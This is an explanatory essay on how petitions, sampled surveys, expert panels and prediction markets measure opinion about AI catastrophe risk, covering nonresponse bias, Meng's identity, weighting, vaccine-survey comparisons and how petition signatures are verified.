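# Petitions, Surveys, Expert Panels and Prediction Markets as Measures of Opinion on AI Risk

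## Four ways of measuring opinion about AI catastrophe

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to work out how often they happen, so researchers, campaigners and forecasters who want to know how serious the danger is have asked people what they think. They ask about extinction-level outcomes and catastrophes. An extinction-level outcome is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. A catastrophe is a very large harm short of that, with a threshold that varies by study from about a million deaths to hundreds of millions.

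Published measures of opinion about AI catastrophe come from petitions, sampled surveys, expert panels and prediction markets. These methods differ in who takes part and what participants are asked to do.

### The four instruments

A petition is a fixed text to which people add their names. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is one sentence long, and its signers agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Petitions differ in who may sign. Anyone who fills in a name, email address, country and postal code can join Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 petition for a global slowdown. The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) instead collected the names of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced models. Both petitions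 produce a list of names and a total, but their forms have no box for people who read the text and disagree, so they cannot show what percentage of readers agree.

The organisers of a sampled survey invite everyone on a list, or a random sample of them, and ask each person the same questions. The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run in several rounds since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, for which the organisers invited the people they could reach who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. Among other things, they asked what probability respondents put on future AI advances causing an extinction-level outcome. Organisers can summarise such a survey by a typical answer, usually the median, or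 by the share of respondents whose answer is above a given threshold.

The organisers of an expert panel choose the participants and ask them to do more work than most survey respondents would accept. Some use the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see the group's results before each new round. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For each risk within their own field, the panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They then saw the distribution of the group's ratings and the reasons for them, and could revise their own. Other panels forecast stated events by stated dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to survey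 AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) every month. A panel's result is usually a median or mean probability.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event occurs. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, observers read the price as a 30% chance of the event. A trader with $10,000 at stake can move the price much further than a trader with $10, so the price does not represent the average view of any identifiable group.

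### Why the figures do not match

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. By the institute's count, it has 134,015 signatures. The median researcher in the 2023 ESPAI gave a 5% chance of an extinction-level outcome. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 types of AI risk it considered. A newcomer could take these figures to mean, respectively, that there is a mass movement against advanced AI, that specialists think the worst is unlikely, and that specialists think disaster is close.

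Prediction markets do not provide a comparable number. Nobody could collect winnings on human extinction, so traders lack the usual reason to bet according to their honest opinions. More generally, Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people game the rules for settling them. The nearest substitute is Metaculus, a website where users submit probabilities instead of buying contracts. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Metaculus users put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with about 3 percentage points of that due to AI.

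The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic any harm above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. The choice of event makes a large difference even within one panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The same panel's median was 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by that year.

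The mismatch also comes from how people gave their opinion. They may have endorsed a statement, reported a belief or given a probability, and these are easy to confuse.

People can sign the same statement for quite different reasons, and a count of signatures doesn't distinguish between them. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing frontier AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow in order to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic cited the liberties of the free world and general prosperity.

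Readers also can't infer from a signature how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction from AI is only 1% could consistently sign the 2023 statement, since a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% might refuse, perhaps because they dislike the comparison with nuclear war or the other signers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed both the 2023 statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. He has also put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). He gave that estimate separately, because the Center for AI Safety did not ask its signers for a number.

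Pollsters usually measure what people believe with yes-or-no questions, which lose a lot of information about unlikely events. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet almost half of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A yes-or-no question about whether AI will turn out well would have grouped them with people who see no danger at all.

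A probability is more informative, provided that the reader knows the event, the deadline and any conditions it refers to. Even careful organisers can misdescribe a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, because it had presented panellists' predictions of what other panellists would say as their own probabilities for the event.

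### Who gets counted

An invented example covers most of the remaining terms, which concern how people come to be in the results. A university department has 1,000 members, and its head wants to know how many of them give AI at least a 10% chance of causing an extinction-level outcome. The 1,000 members are the target population, the group the claim is about. The head emails the question to everyone on the staff mailing list, which has only 900 names because the office never added 100 visiting researchers. This list is the sampling frame, the list of people who could have been invited to answer. One hundred people reply, 40 of them say yes, and the department newsletter reports 40%.

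Suppose 200 of the 900 people on the list hold the view. Forty of them replied, or one in five, because they care about the subject. Only 60 of the other 700 replied, or about one in twelve. Everyone answered honestly, but 40% of those who replied hold the view, compared with 22% of the list. The newsletter's figure suffers from nonresponse bias, the error that arises when invited people who don't answer hold different views from those who do. The 100 visiting researchers are not on the list, so sending it more reminders would not reveal their views. If all of them hold the view, the figure for the department is 30%, and if none do, it is 20%.

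If the head had instead pinned up a poster with a link, there would have been no invitation list and people would have decided for themselves whether to take part, which is called self-selection. If 100 people replied, the response rate would be unknown, and some replies might come from outside the department. Gaps in the list, nonresponse and self-selection can all produce a selection effect, which is a difference between a result and the truth about the target population caused by how people came to be counted.

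A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording, format or order when the matter asked about stays the same. It would remain even if every member of the department replied. The head could test for one by randomly splitting the mailing list in half, giving one half an empty box for typing a percentage and the other a row of options that begins at "less than one in a million". If the two halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the format is responsible.

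These effects are rarely easy to separate in real cases. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave to a question adapted from the ESPAI. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, against 5% among the AI researchers in the ESPAI. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, which probably explains much of the gap. But the organisers had also added a qualification to the question, offered bands instead of a free number, and asked it more than two years later, after considerable progress in AI.

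### Who is an expert

People disagree about who counts as an "expert", which complicates any claim about what experts believe. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran into this problem in the 1980s, when he noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. This made it unclear what "expert" meant. The spread of views on AI is at least as wide. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. ("P(doom)" is the informal name for this probability.) Any sensible definition of an AI expert would include both, so the average estimate depends on how many people with each view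 the organisers include.

No rule for choosing experts is neutral. Grace and colleagues chose people who had recently published at a leading AI venue, a rule that brings in people who know how the systems work. Field found that many such people have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Saeri and colleagues wanted people who knew about the harms, so they required at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. That rule brings in people who have thought about the question, many of them presumably because it already worried them. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than their colleagues. The labels on a petition also involve a choice. The Center for AI Safety lists Amodei among its "AI Scientists" and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, among its "Other Notable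 Figures".

### Five things a reader may want to conclude

A figure can be good evidence for one conclusion and nearly useless as evidence for another. Readers of research on AI risk usually want to draw one of the following five conclusions.

1. Some credible people hold the view. A handful of genuine names is enough. This was roughly the purpose of the 2023 statement, whose organisers wanted to make it widely known that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

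2. A certain share of a group holds the view. This needs a defined target population, a sampling frame that covers it, and some reason to think that the people who declined resemble those who answered. A large total does not help. If 5,000 people sign a petition, they could be most of a profession or a tiny fraction of it.

3. The event has a certain likelihood. This is a claim about the world, and a perfect measurement of opinion would not establish it, because a whole profession can be wrong. Saeri and colleagues note that their percentages summarise expert belief and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. The distinction is easy to lose in a headline. On MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page for the same study, the first takeaway is that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", although the next sentence makes clear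 that this is what experts judged.

4. Opinion has moved. The organisers have to put the same question to the same people, or to people chosen in the same way. In the ESPAI, the share of respondents giving at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Between the two rounds the organisers had gone from two venues to six, so they checked that authors from the original two answered much like the rest. LEAP has an easier task because it goes back to a standing panel. In its eighth wave it repeated a question from its first, about AI's effect on society by 2040, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. A petition's total hardly ever goes down, whatever happens to opinion.

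5. People hold the view strongly. A high probability is not the same as a strong conviction, since a person can say 30% and drop to 5% after a short conversation. Ratings of "concern" do not settle it either. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents may have called a scenario concerning because they thought it likely, because they thought it disastrous, or both. When Saeri and colleagues had their panel pick three top concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24, though it ranked only twentieth for severity. To measure strength, organisers would have to ask how sure people are, or what they would give up to act on the view, and a signature that takes a minute to add is weak evidence of either.

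## Estimating how far selection could move a result

Nonrespondents' answers are unknown, but a reader can work out how far they would have to differ from respondents' answers for a published share or median to be badly wrong, and then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

### The response ratio

Call the true share of a group that holds some view p, and the share among respondents s. The response ratio, r, is the response rate of people who hold the view divided by the response rate of people who don't. In a group of N people, if holders answer at rate a and the others at rate b, the respondents include paN holders and (1 − p)bN others. Dividing the first number by the second, and writing r for a/b, gives:

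s / (1 − s) = r × p / (1 − p)

The odds of a view are the share of people who hold it divided by the share who don't. The odds among respondents equal the true odds multiplied by the response ratio, which is the response rate of those who hold the view divided by that of everyone else. In the university department from the previous section, holders of the view replied at 20% and the others at 8.6%, a ratio of 2.33. The true odds were 200 to 700, or 0.286. Multiplying by 2.33 gives 0.667, or 40 to 60, which matches the newsletter's 40%.

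To estimate the true share from a real survey, the reader can divide the odds among respondents by a guess at how many times as likely people with the view were to answer as people without it. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The odds are 58/42, or 1.38. If researchers with that view were 1.38 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true odds were 1 and the true share was 50%.

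About 20,000 researchers received the invitation and 2,778 answered. Suppose the 20,000 were evenly split, with 10,000 on each side. The published 58% would then mean that 1,611 people on one side replied, a response rate of 16.1%, and 1,167 on the other, a rate of 11.7%. A gap of less than five percentage points in response rates is enough to turn an even split into an apparent majority.

The 38% share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance is harder to attribute to selection. For the true share to be half that, 19%, worried researchers would have to have answered at about 2.6 times the rate of the others (28% against less than 11%).

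| Response ratio | True share if 58% of respondents gave at least 5% | True share if 38% of respondents gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 67% | 48% |
| 1 (no selection) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.38 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% |
| 2.6 | 35% | 19% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |

The claim that most AI researchers give extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance is fragile, but the claim that a sizeable minority gives them at least a 10% chance would hold even under quite severe selection. If researchers in that minority were three times as likely to respond as other researchers, they would still make up one in six of all AI researchers.

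The same method works for a median, because a median moves when the share of answers above or below a given value crosses 50%. The ESPAI median of 5% would fall below 5% if researchers who gave 5% or more were more than 1.38 times as likely to answer as those who gave less. It would rise to 10% only if researchers who gave less than 10% were more than 1.6 times as likely to answer as those who gave 10% or more.

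Readers argued about what ratio is plausible when AI Impacts posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter thought the response rate of 15% (counting only working email addresses) was far too low to rule out a serious bias, and pointed out that some leading medical journals ask for at least 60%. Another estimated that a ratio of 3 would cut a figure of 40% to about 20%, but considered that implausibly large for a survey that presented itself as being about progress in AI. This commenter thought a ratio of around 1.5 in either direction was more likely, which would put the true figure between 30% and 50%.

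The arithmetic is right, but the defender's guess of 1.5 is above the ratio of 1.38 that would remove the majority for "at least 5%".

The 1.5 is also somewhat doubtful, because the commenter took it from the largest gaps in response between kinds of researcher, such as academics and people in industry. Such gaps lead to smaller gaps in response between people with different opinions. Suppose academics are 1.6 times as likely to answer as people in industry, and that academics make up 60% of those who hold a view and 50% of those who don't. The response ratio for the view is then (0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4) / (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5), or about 1.05. A ratio of 1.38 would need a more direct link between opinion and response, for example if people who worry about AI find a survey on its future more worth their time. Gaps between kinds of researcher are very weak evidence of such a link.

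The odds formula does not include the response rate. A survey's organisers could raise the response rate from 14% to 50% by paying people more. If both sides' response rates rose by the same factor, so that 58% of one half of those invited and 42% of the other half responded, the result would still be 58%. A higher response rate does narrow the range of possible true shares. The true share behind the ESPAI's 58% could be anything from 8% to 94%, depending on how the people who did not respond would have answered. With a 60% response rate the range would be 35% to 75%, which still includes both a majority and a minority.

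### Meng's identity

The odds formula applies to yes-or-no questions. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a more general formula, which also shows what a large sample is worth when people have selected themselves into it. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, was trying to answer a practical question about whether to trust a small survey with a decent response rate or a huge dataset that nobody had sampled properly. His formula is:

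error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average among people who answered minus the average for the whole population. The fraction of the population that answered is f, and the standard deviation of opinion across the population is σ. For a yes-or-no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than 0.5. The remaining term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between a person's opinion and whether that person answered (1 if they did, 0 if they didn't).

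The derivation of the formula uses a variable, "answered", that is 1 for the fraction f of people who responded and 0 for the rest. The average opinion among respondents is the population average of (answered × opinion) divided by f. Subtracting the population's average opinion leaves the covariance between answered and opinion, divided by f. That covariance is their correlation times their two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of answered is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. It requires no assumption about why people answered, only that their recorded answers are accurate.

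For the ESPAI, f is 2,778 out of about 20,000, or 0.139, so the square root of (1 − f)/f is 2.49. If the true share is 50%, σ is 0.5. The same 8-point error would then require a correlation of 0.08 / (2.49 × 0.5), or about 0.064.

That correlation is tiny by the usual standards of social science, but this is less reassuring here because the maximum is well below 1. When only 14% of people answer and opinion splits evenly, the correlation cannot exceed 0.40, and it reaches that value only if every respondent holds the view.

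Meng then asks how large a simple random sample would have to be to have the same typical error. He calls this the effective sample size, and it is approximately:

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.064, the ESPAI's effective sample size is about 39. A random sample of 39 people has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, compared with about 2 points for a random sample of 2,778, the number of replies the survey received. The figure of 39 depends entirely on the assumed 8-point error. Effective sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so an error of 2 points would give about 625.

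Inviting more people would not have reduced the error from selection. The ESPAI grew from 738 respondents in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, which cuts the conventional margin of error from about 3.7 points to 1.9. An 8-point selection error would have stayed at 8 points, and the narrower margin would have made an error that large look less likely. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

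The survey alone cannot provide an estimate of ρ, because it has no data on people who did not respond. Meng suggests following up some of the nonrespondents, or borrowing an estimate from a similar survey where the true value later became known.

Meng compared a large survey of voters in the 2016 US presidential election with the results in each state. The correlation between answering and voting for Donald Trump averaged about −0.005, meaning that Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to respond. He then imagined pooling all the late polls, which he guessed might cover 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the pooled polls would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The square root in the formula is almost 10 when 1% of people answer, so a correlation of −0.005 produces an error of 2.5 points, enough to predict the wrong winner in a close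 election.

### A survey of 250,000 people

The largest demonstration outside elections comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys' estimates of how many US adults had received a first vaccine dose with the count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

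| | Facebook survey | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| How people came in | Invitation in the news feed of active Facebook users | Text or email to households with known contact details | Panel that Ipsos recruits by post from a random sample of addresses |
| Share of invited people who took part | 1% | 6–8% | 50% |
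| Overestimate by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

Facebook ran the first survey with university researchers, and the US Census Bureau ran the second with other government agencies, so neither was careless. Both drew random samples from a list. But the Facebook list left out everyone who didn't use Facebook, and the Census Bureau had phone or email details for only about 81% of the households on its master list. Ipsos, a polling company, gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no connection at home.

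The Facebook survey's margins of error were too small to see on a graph, but its vaccination estimates were wrong. Bradley and colleagues calculate that its effective sample size for estimating vaccination was less than 10 in April 2021. The Axios-Ipsos survey's margins were much wider, and they included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

These errors can also be expressed as response ratios. By April about half of US adults had had a first dose. For a survey to overestimate a share of 50–60% by 17 points, vaccinated people have to be a little over twice as likely to end up in the results as unvaccinated people. For the 4.2-point error, the ratio is only about 1.2. The larger ratio occurred in a survey whose organisers had tried to correct for selection, although the defender in the argument about the ESPAI doubted that even a ratio of 2 was realistic.

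It doesn't follow that the ESPAI has a ratio of 2, because vaccination could be linked to trust in institutions and willingness to fill in their questionnaires in a way that views on AI extinction are not. Some of the gap may also come from misreporting or question wording, since the Axios-Ipsos question differed from the other two. The CDC's count has errors as well, but Bradley and colleagues still found large biases when they assumed it was off by up to 10%.

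Similar errors have turned up in other countries. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India the Facebook-based survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points, compared with 14 for a designed survey of about 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates among people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and 29 of the 34 surveys were off by more than chance would explain. An 8-point error in the ESPAI would not be unusual by comparison.

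Selection can bias small surveys too. Bradley and colleagues examined three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the CDC figure. They attribute the better performance of Axios-Ipsos mostly to the effort that went into recruiting its panel.

Selection can distort a survey's trend as well as its level. In the vaccine surveys, the errors grew from a few points in January 2021 to 14 and 17 points in May, so the two big surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. This weakens a common defence of biased surveys, that the bias stays about the same and the trend is therefore right even if the level is wrong. The forum commenter who defended the ESPAI made a mild version of this argument. The errors could have grown even if people didn't change how they respond to surveys. As vaccination came to depend more on personal choice than on eligibility, it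 could line up more closely with the kind of person who answers. Something similar could happen with AI risk if the topic becomes more political, since people who usually answer surveys might then hold different opinions from people who usually ignore them.

### What weighting can repair

When some groups answer more than others, pollsters correct for it by weighting, which means counting each reply from an under-represented group more heavily. The department example can show how much this helps. Suppose the 900 people on its mailing list are 300 staff and 600 students, and 100 in each group hold the view. Sixty staff reply, 28 of whom hold it, and 40 students reply, 12 of whom hold it, which gives the same 40 out of 100 as before.

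Each staff reply stands for 5 people (300/60) and each student reply for 15 (600/40). The weighted share is (28 × 5 + 12 × 15) / 900, or 35.6%, while the true share is 22.2%. Weighting has removed the error that arose because staff replied more often than students and were also more likely to hold the view, but not the error that arose because, within each group, people who hold the view replied about twice as often as people who don't. Weighting removes all of the error only if, within every group, the view is as common among people who replied as among people who didn't.

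The vaccine surveys had the same problem. People with no education beyond high school were 39% of US adults but only 14% of those who answered the Household Pulse. The Census Bureau weighted them back up to 39%, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. The Facebook survey's organisers did not weight on education, which added to its error but doesn't explain most of it. Bradley and colleagues tested this by reweighting one Axios-Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, the main variables behind the Facebook weights. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate at that time was 11 points too high, so most of the difference came from who was in the data before weighting.

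Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. When some replies count for much more than others, the result depends heavily on a few people. The standard adjustment is to divide the sample size by 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). This reduces the department's 100 replies to the equivalent of 77, and the Household Pulse's 75,000 to roughly 16,000. In Meng's formula, weights can shrink ρ while making the middle term larger, so they improve the estimate only if the first effect is larger.

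The organisers of a survey of AI researchers could weight by employer, country or number of citations, which they can look up for people who never reply. If these characteristics have little to do with opinions on extinction, the weighted and unweighted results will be almost the same. That similarity would rule out only bias that works through those characteristics. To weight on the opinion itself, the organisers would already need to know how many researchers fear extinction, and there is no official count. Vaccine pollsters did have one, and in June 2021 one US polling group began weighting its Covid surveys to the CDC's vaccination count.

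### Why the calculation fails for an open petition

Since nobody can sign against a petition, the share of "respondents" who agree with it is always 100%. The odds of agreement are infinite, and dividing them by any response ratio leaves them infinite.

Meng's formula also fails for an open petition. The fraction f is the number of signatures divided by the size of the population, and nobody can say whether that population is everyone who saw the page, everyone who heard about the campaign, or every adult in the world. Choosing a population would still leave the error unknown. The average among signers is always 1, so the error is 1 − p, where p is the share of the population that agrees, and that share is what the reader wanted to know.

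That leaves only the worst-case range, in which the share of a population that agrees with a petition lies between the fraction who signed and 100%. The Future of Life Institute's statement has 134,015 signatures, so the range among the world's adults runs from a few thousandths of one percent to 100%.

An open web poll is slightly better, because people can vote for either side. Readers can put any ratio into the odds formula, but without an invitation list there is no response rate to limit which ratios are plausible. If campaigners share the link and their supporters are ten times as likely to vote as everyone else, a poll result of 58% support is consistent with true support of 12%.

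A petition's lower limit on support is informative when a large share of a countable group, such as the staff of a few named companies, has signed. That limit holds only if the signatures come from real members of the group.

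## Checking that the signatures on a petition are real

Anyone can type any name into a web form, so petition organisers need a way to remove false entries. Many describe their signatures simply as "verified", which can mean anything from an automatic email to a phone call.

### What a check can establish

If somebody signs a petition for AI company staff as "Jane Smith, research scientist, Google", the organisers could check five things about the entry.

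Organizers could check that the signer controls the email address on the form, usually by sending a link to the address and counting the signature only when somebody clicks it. This is cheap and stops people from signing with other people's addresses. It doesn't connect the address with the name, since anyone can open a free mailbox and call themselves Jane Smith.

Organisers could check that each signer is the person they claim to be. Governments can do this by matching signers against official records. Under the European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official petition scheme, 18 of the 27 member states require signers' national identity or passport numbers, according to *Resilient Civic Participation*, a post by IPTF, a privacy task force in the Ethereum blockchain project. Private organisers don't have such records, so they have to contact the named person through a channel they already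 trust.

Petition organizers could check employment, usually by emailing a confirmation link to the signer's work address. A click on the link shows that the company had given the signer an address on that day. Contractors and interns often have one too, so the click doesn't show that the signer was a permanent employee.

Petition organizers could check that nobody has signed twice. For this they need something that each person has only one of, and email addresses are a poor choice. The petition platform Change.org counts one signature per address. According to its help page, *Understand signature counts and why they fluctuate*, it may also remove addresses containing a "+" symbol. Many mail services deliver messages for jane+1 and jane+2 to the same mailbox, so one person can create as many such addresses as they like.

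Finally, they could check consent, meaning that Jane Smith agreed to this text and to the appearance of her name under it.

| Check | Controls the address | Is the person named | Works at the company | Signed only once | Agreed to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link sent to any email address | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Link sent to a work address | Yes | Usually | Yes, on that day | Usually | Usually |
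| Photo of a staff badge | No | Probably | Probably | Only if the organisers keep a record | Probably |
| Public post from the person's own account | No | Yes, if the account is genuine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contact by a route the organisers already trust | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### False names on the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Before the press embargo ended, the names at the top of the list included Bill Gates and Sam Altman, whose company the letter was aimed at. The journalist Brandon Gorrell asked the institute about them and reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the institute's Anthony Aguirre replied that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting.

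Altman's name appeared again after the embargo ended and the letter spread on Twitter. The rapper Ja Rule's name also appeared, and readers found the names of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who had not signed, and Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China". Once the page had more than 1,100 names, the institute stopped adding new ones so that its vetting could catch up, but it kept collecting signatures. It told readers that it had independently and directly verified the names near the top.

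Five false entries among 1,100 change the total by less than half a percent, but they made the list less reliable as evidence that particular people had signed, which was the main reason to look at it. People who worked in AI told Gorrell they "didn't trust any of it". The genuine names had to be confirmed from outside the list. A Reuters reporter established that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, had signed, and the institute's president vouched for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

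The institute had published names first and deleted the false ones when somebody noticed. Two months later the Center for AI Safety held back each name for its one-sentence statement on extinction until the signer had confirmed a work email address, and it looked further into addresses it could not tie to the person. The checks caused problems too. Some genuine signers overlooked the confirmation email, so the organisers had to make it more prominent and warn people on the form to expect it. Supporters complained that people they had persuaded to sign could not find their own names. The organisers also published only names above a certain level of prominence, so a name's absence did not show that the person hadn't signed.

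The Future of Life Institute now puts every published signature through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a review by its vetting team. It marks signers as "verified" only if its staff have been in direct contact with them or they have publicly declared that they signed, in which case it links to the declaration. An unmarked name has therefore passed some checks, but possibly nobody has asked the person about it. Readers can use the link to judge whether the account that made a declaration is genuine, but they have to rely on the institute's word for direct contact.

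### Signers who rate one another

Checking the 134,015 names on the institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* by hand, at one minute each, would take one person more than a year of 40-hour weeks. On the statement's website, signers do part of this work by reviewing each other's form entries and any linked social media accounts, then judging whether each signer is genuine and how notable they are. The operators combine these judgements using two algorithms. Automated filters also remove some fakes.

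The algorithm for authenticity builds on a method that Srijan Kumar and colleagues published in 2016 for networks whose members rate each other, such as Bitcoin traders scoring one another's trustworthiness. The method gives each member a goodness score from −1 to 1, which measures how much others trust them, and a fairness score from 0 to 1, which measures how reliable their own ratings are.

goodness of a signer = average of (rater's fairness × rating) over everyone who rated them

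fairness of a rater = 1 − average of (distance between rating and goodness) / 2 over everyone they rated

The distance is divided by 2 because ratings also run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible distance is 2. Each score depends on the other, so the computer starts by giving everyone a fairness of 1 and repeats the two calculations until the scores stop changing.

Suppose ten people rate a fake entry. Three honest raters give it −1 and seven accomplices of the faker give it 1, and none of them has rated anyone else. On the first pass, the entry's goodness is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. The accomplices' ratings are 0.6 away from that, which makes their fairness 0.7. The honest ratings are 1.4 away, which makes the honest raters' fairness 0.3. On the second pass, the entry's goodness is (7 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3)/10, which is 0.4 again, so the scores have settled. The fake entry has a positive score, and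 the honest raters' low fairness will reduce the weight of their ratings of other people.

A long record of sensible ratings would help honest raters, because one disagreement would barely lower their average. But the accomplices can build the same record by first approving signers who are obviously real. The attack can also target genuine signers. If seven people rate one −1 and three rate the same signer 1, the signer's goodness is −0.4, which could get the name taken off the list.

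For notability, the site uses an algorithm based on a 2013 method by Xi Chen and colleagues. A rater sees two signers, A and B, and picks the more notable. The method assigns the signers scores a and b, and assumes that a perfectly reliable rater would pick A with probability

P = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If A's score is 2.2 higher than B's, P is 0.9. Each rater also has a reliability, η, and picks A with probability ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P). A rater with a reliability of 0.9 would pick A 82% of the time. A rater with a reliability of 0.5 would pick A half the time whatever the scores, so that rater's answers give no information about the scores. The computer searches for the scores and reliabilities that best fit all the answers.

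This gives some protection against people who click at random or always get it wrong. It gives much less against a group that answers most comparisons sensibly, earns a high reliability, and then picks its own candidate whenever that candidate comes up. The group's answers would look the same as those of honest raters who knew more about the candidate. The top of the list, where most visitors look, would be misleading, while the total stayed the same.

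Both methods measure agreement, and they work well only if the raters judge independently. The operators of such a site can make coordination harder by randomly choosing which entries each signer sees. If 100 accomplices among 134,015 signers rated as often as everyone else, they would then supply fewer than one in a thousand of the ratings. This defence fails if one person can open thousands of accounts, so the site also needs to check that each person has only one.

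### Letters signed by company staff

When a petition is open only to the staff of particular companies, the most important check is whether signers work there. In February 2026 Google and OpenAI employees began signing *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter about the military use of AI. The organisers were not affiliated with any AI company, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), so they presumably had no staff directory to consult. They accepted a work email address or a staff badge as proof of employment. Signers could remain anonymous to the public, and the organisers promised to delete anonymous signers' data within 24 hours.

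The organisers also disclosed errors in their own checking. This is some reason to trust the list more, since organisers who report no errors may not have looked.

Both forms of proof are risky for a signer who wants to hide from their employer. A company can usually see mail on its own servers, including a petition's confirmation link. A photo of a badge avoids those servers, but it is easier to forge, and it gives the organisers the signer's name and face. Anonymity mattered to many signers. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* reports that roughly half of the signatures were anonymous when the letter had just over 450.

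The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* also allows anonymous signatures. In a copy of the list from 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signers are anonymous. Each of their entries gives only the word "Anonymous" and an employer, so readers can only rely on the organisers to have checked that a real employee signed.

There is more outside evidence for the named signers, at least the prominent ones. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects some of it. Anthropic announced that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and researchers such as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind posted that they had too. Readers can look up the names and employers of less prominent signers, but this won't work for at least six entries that consist of a single word, such as "Jun" or "Winston".

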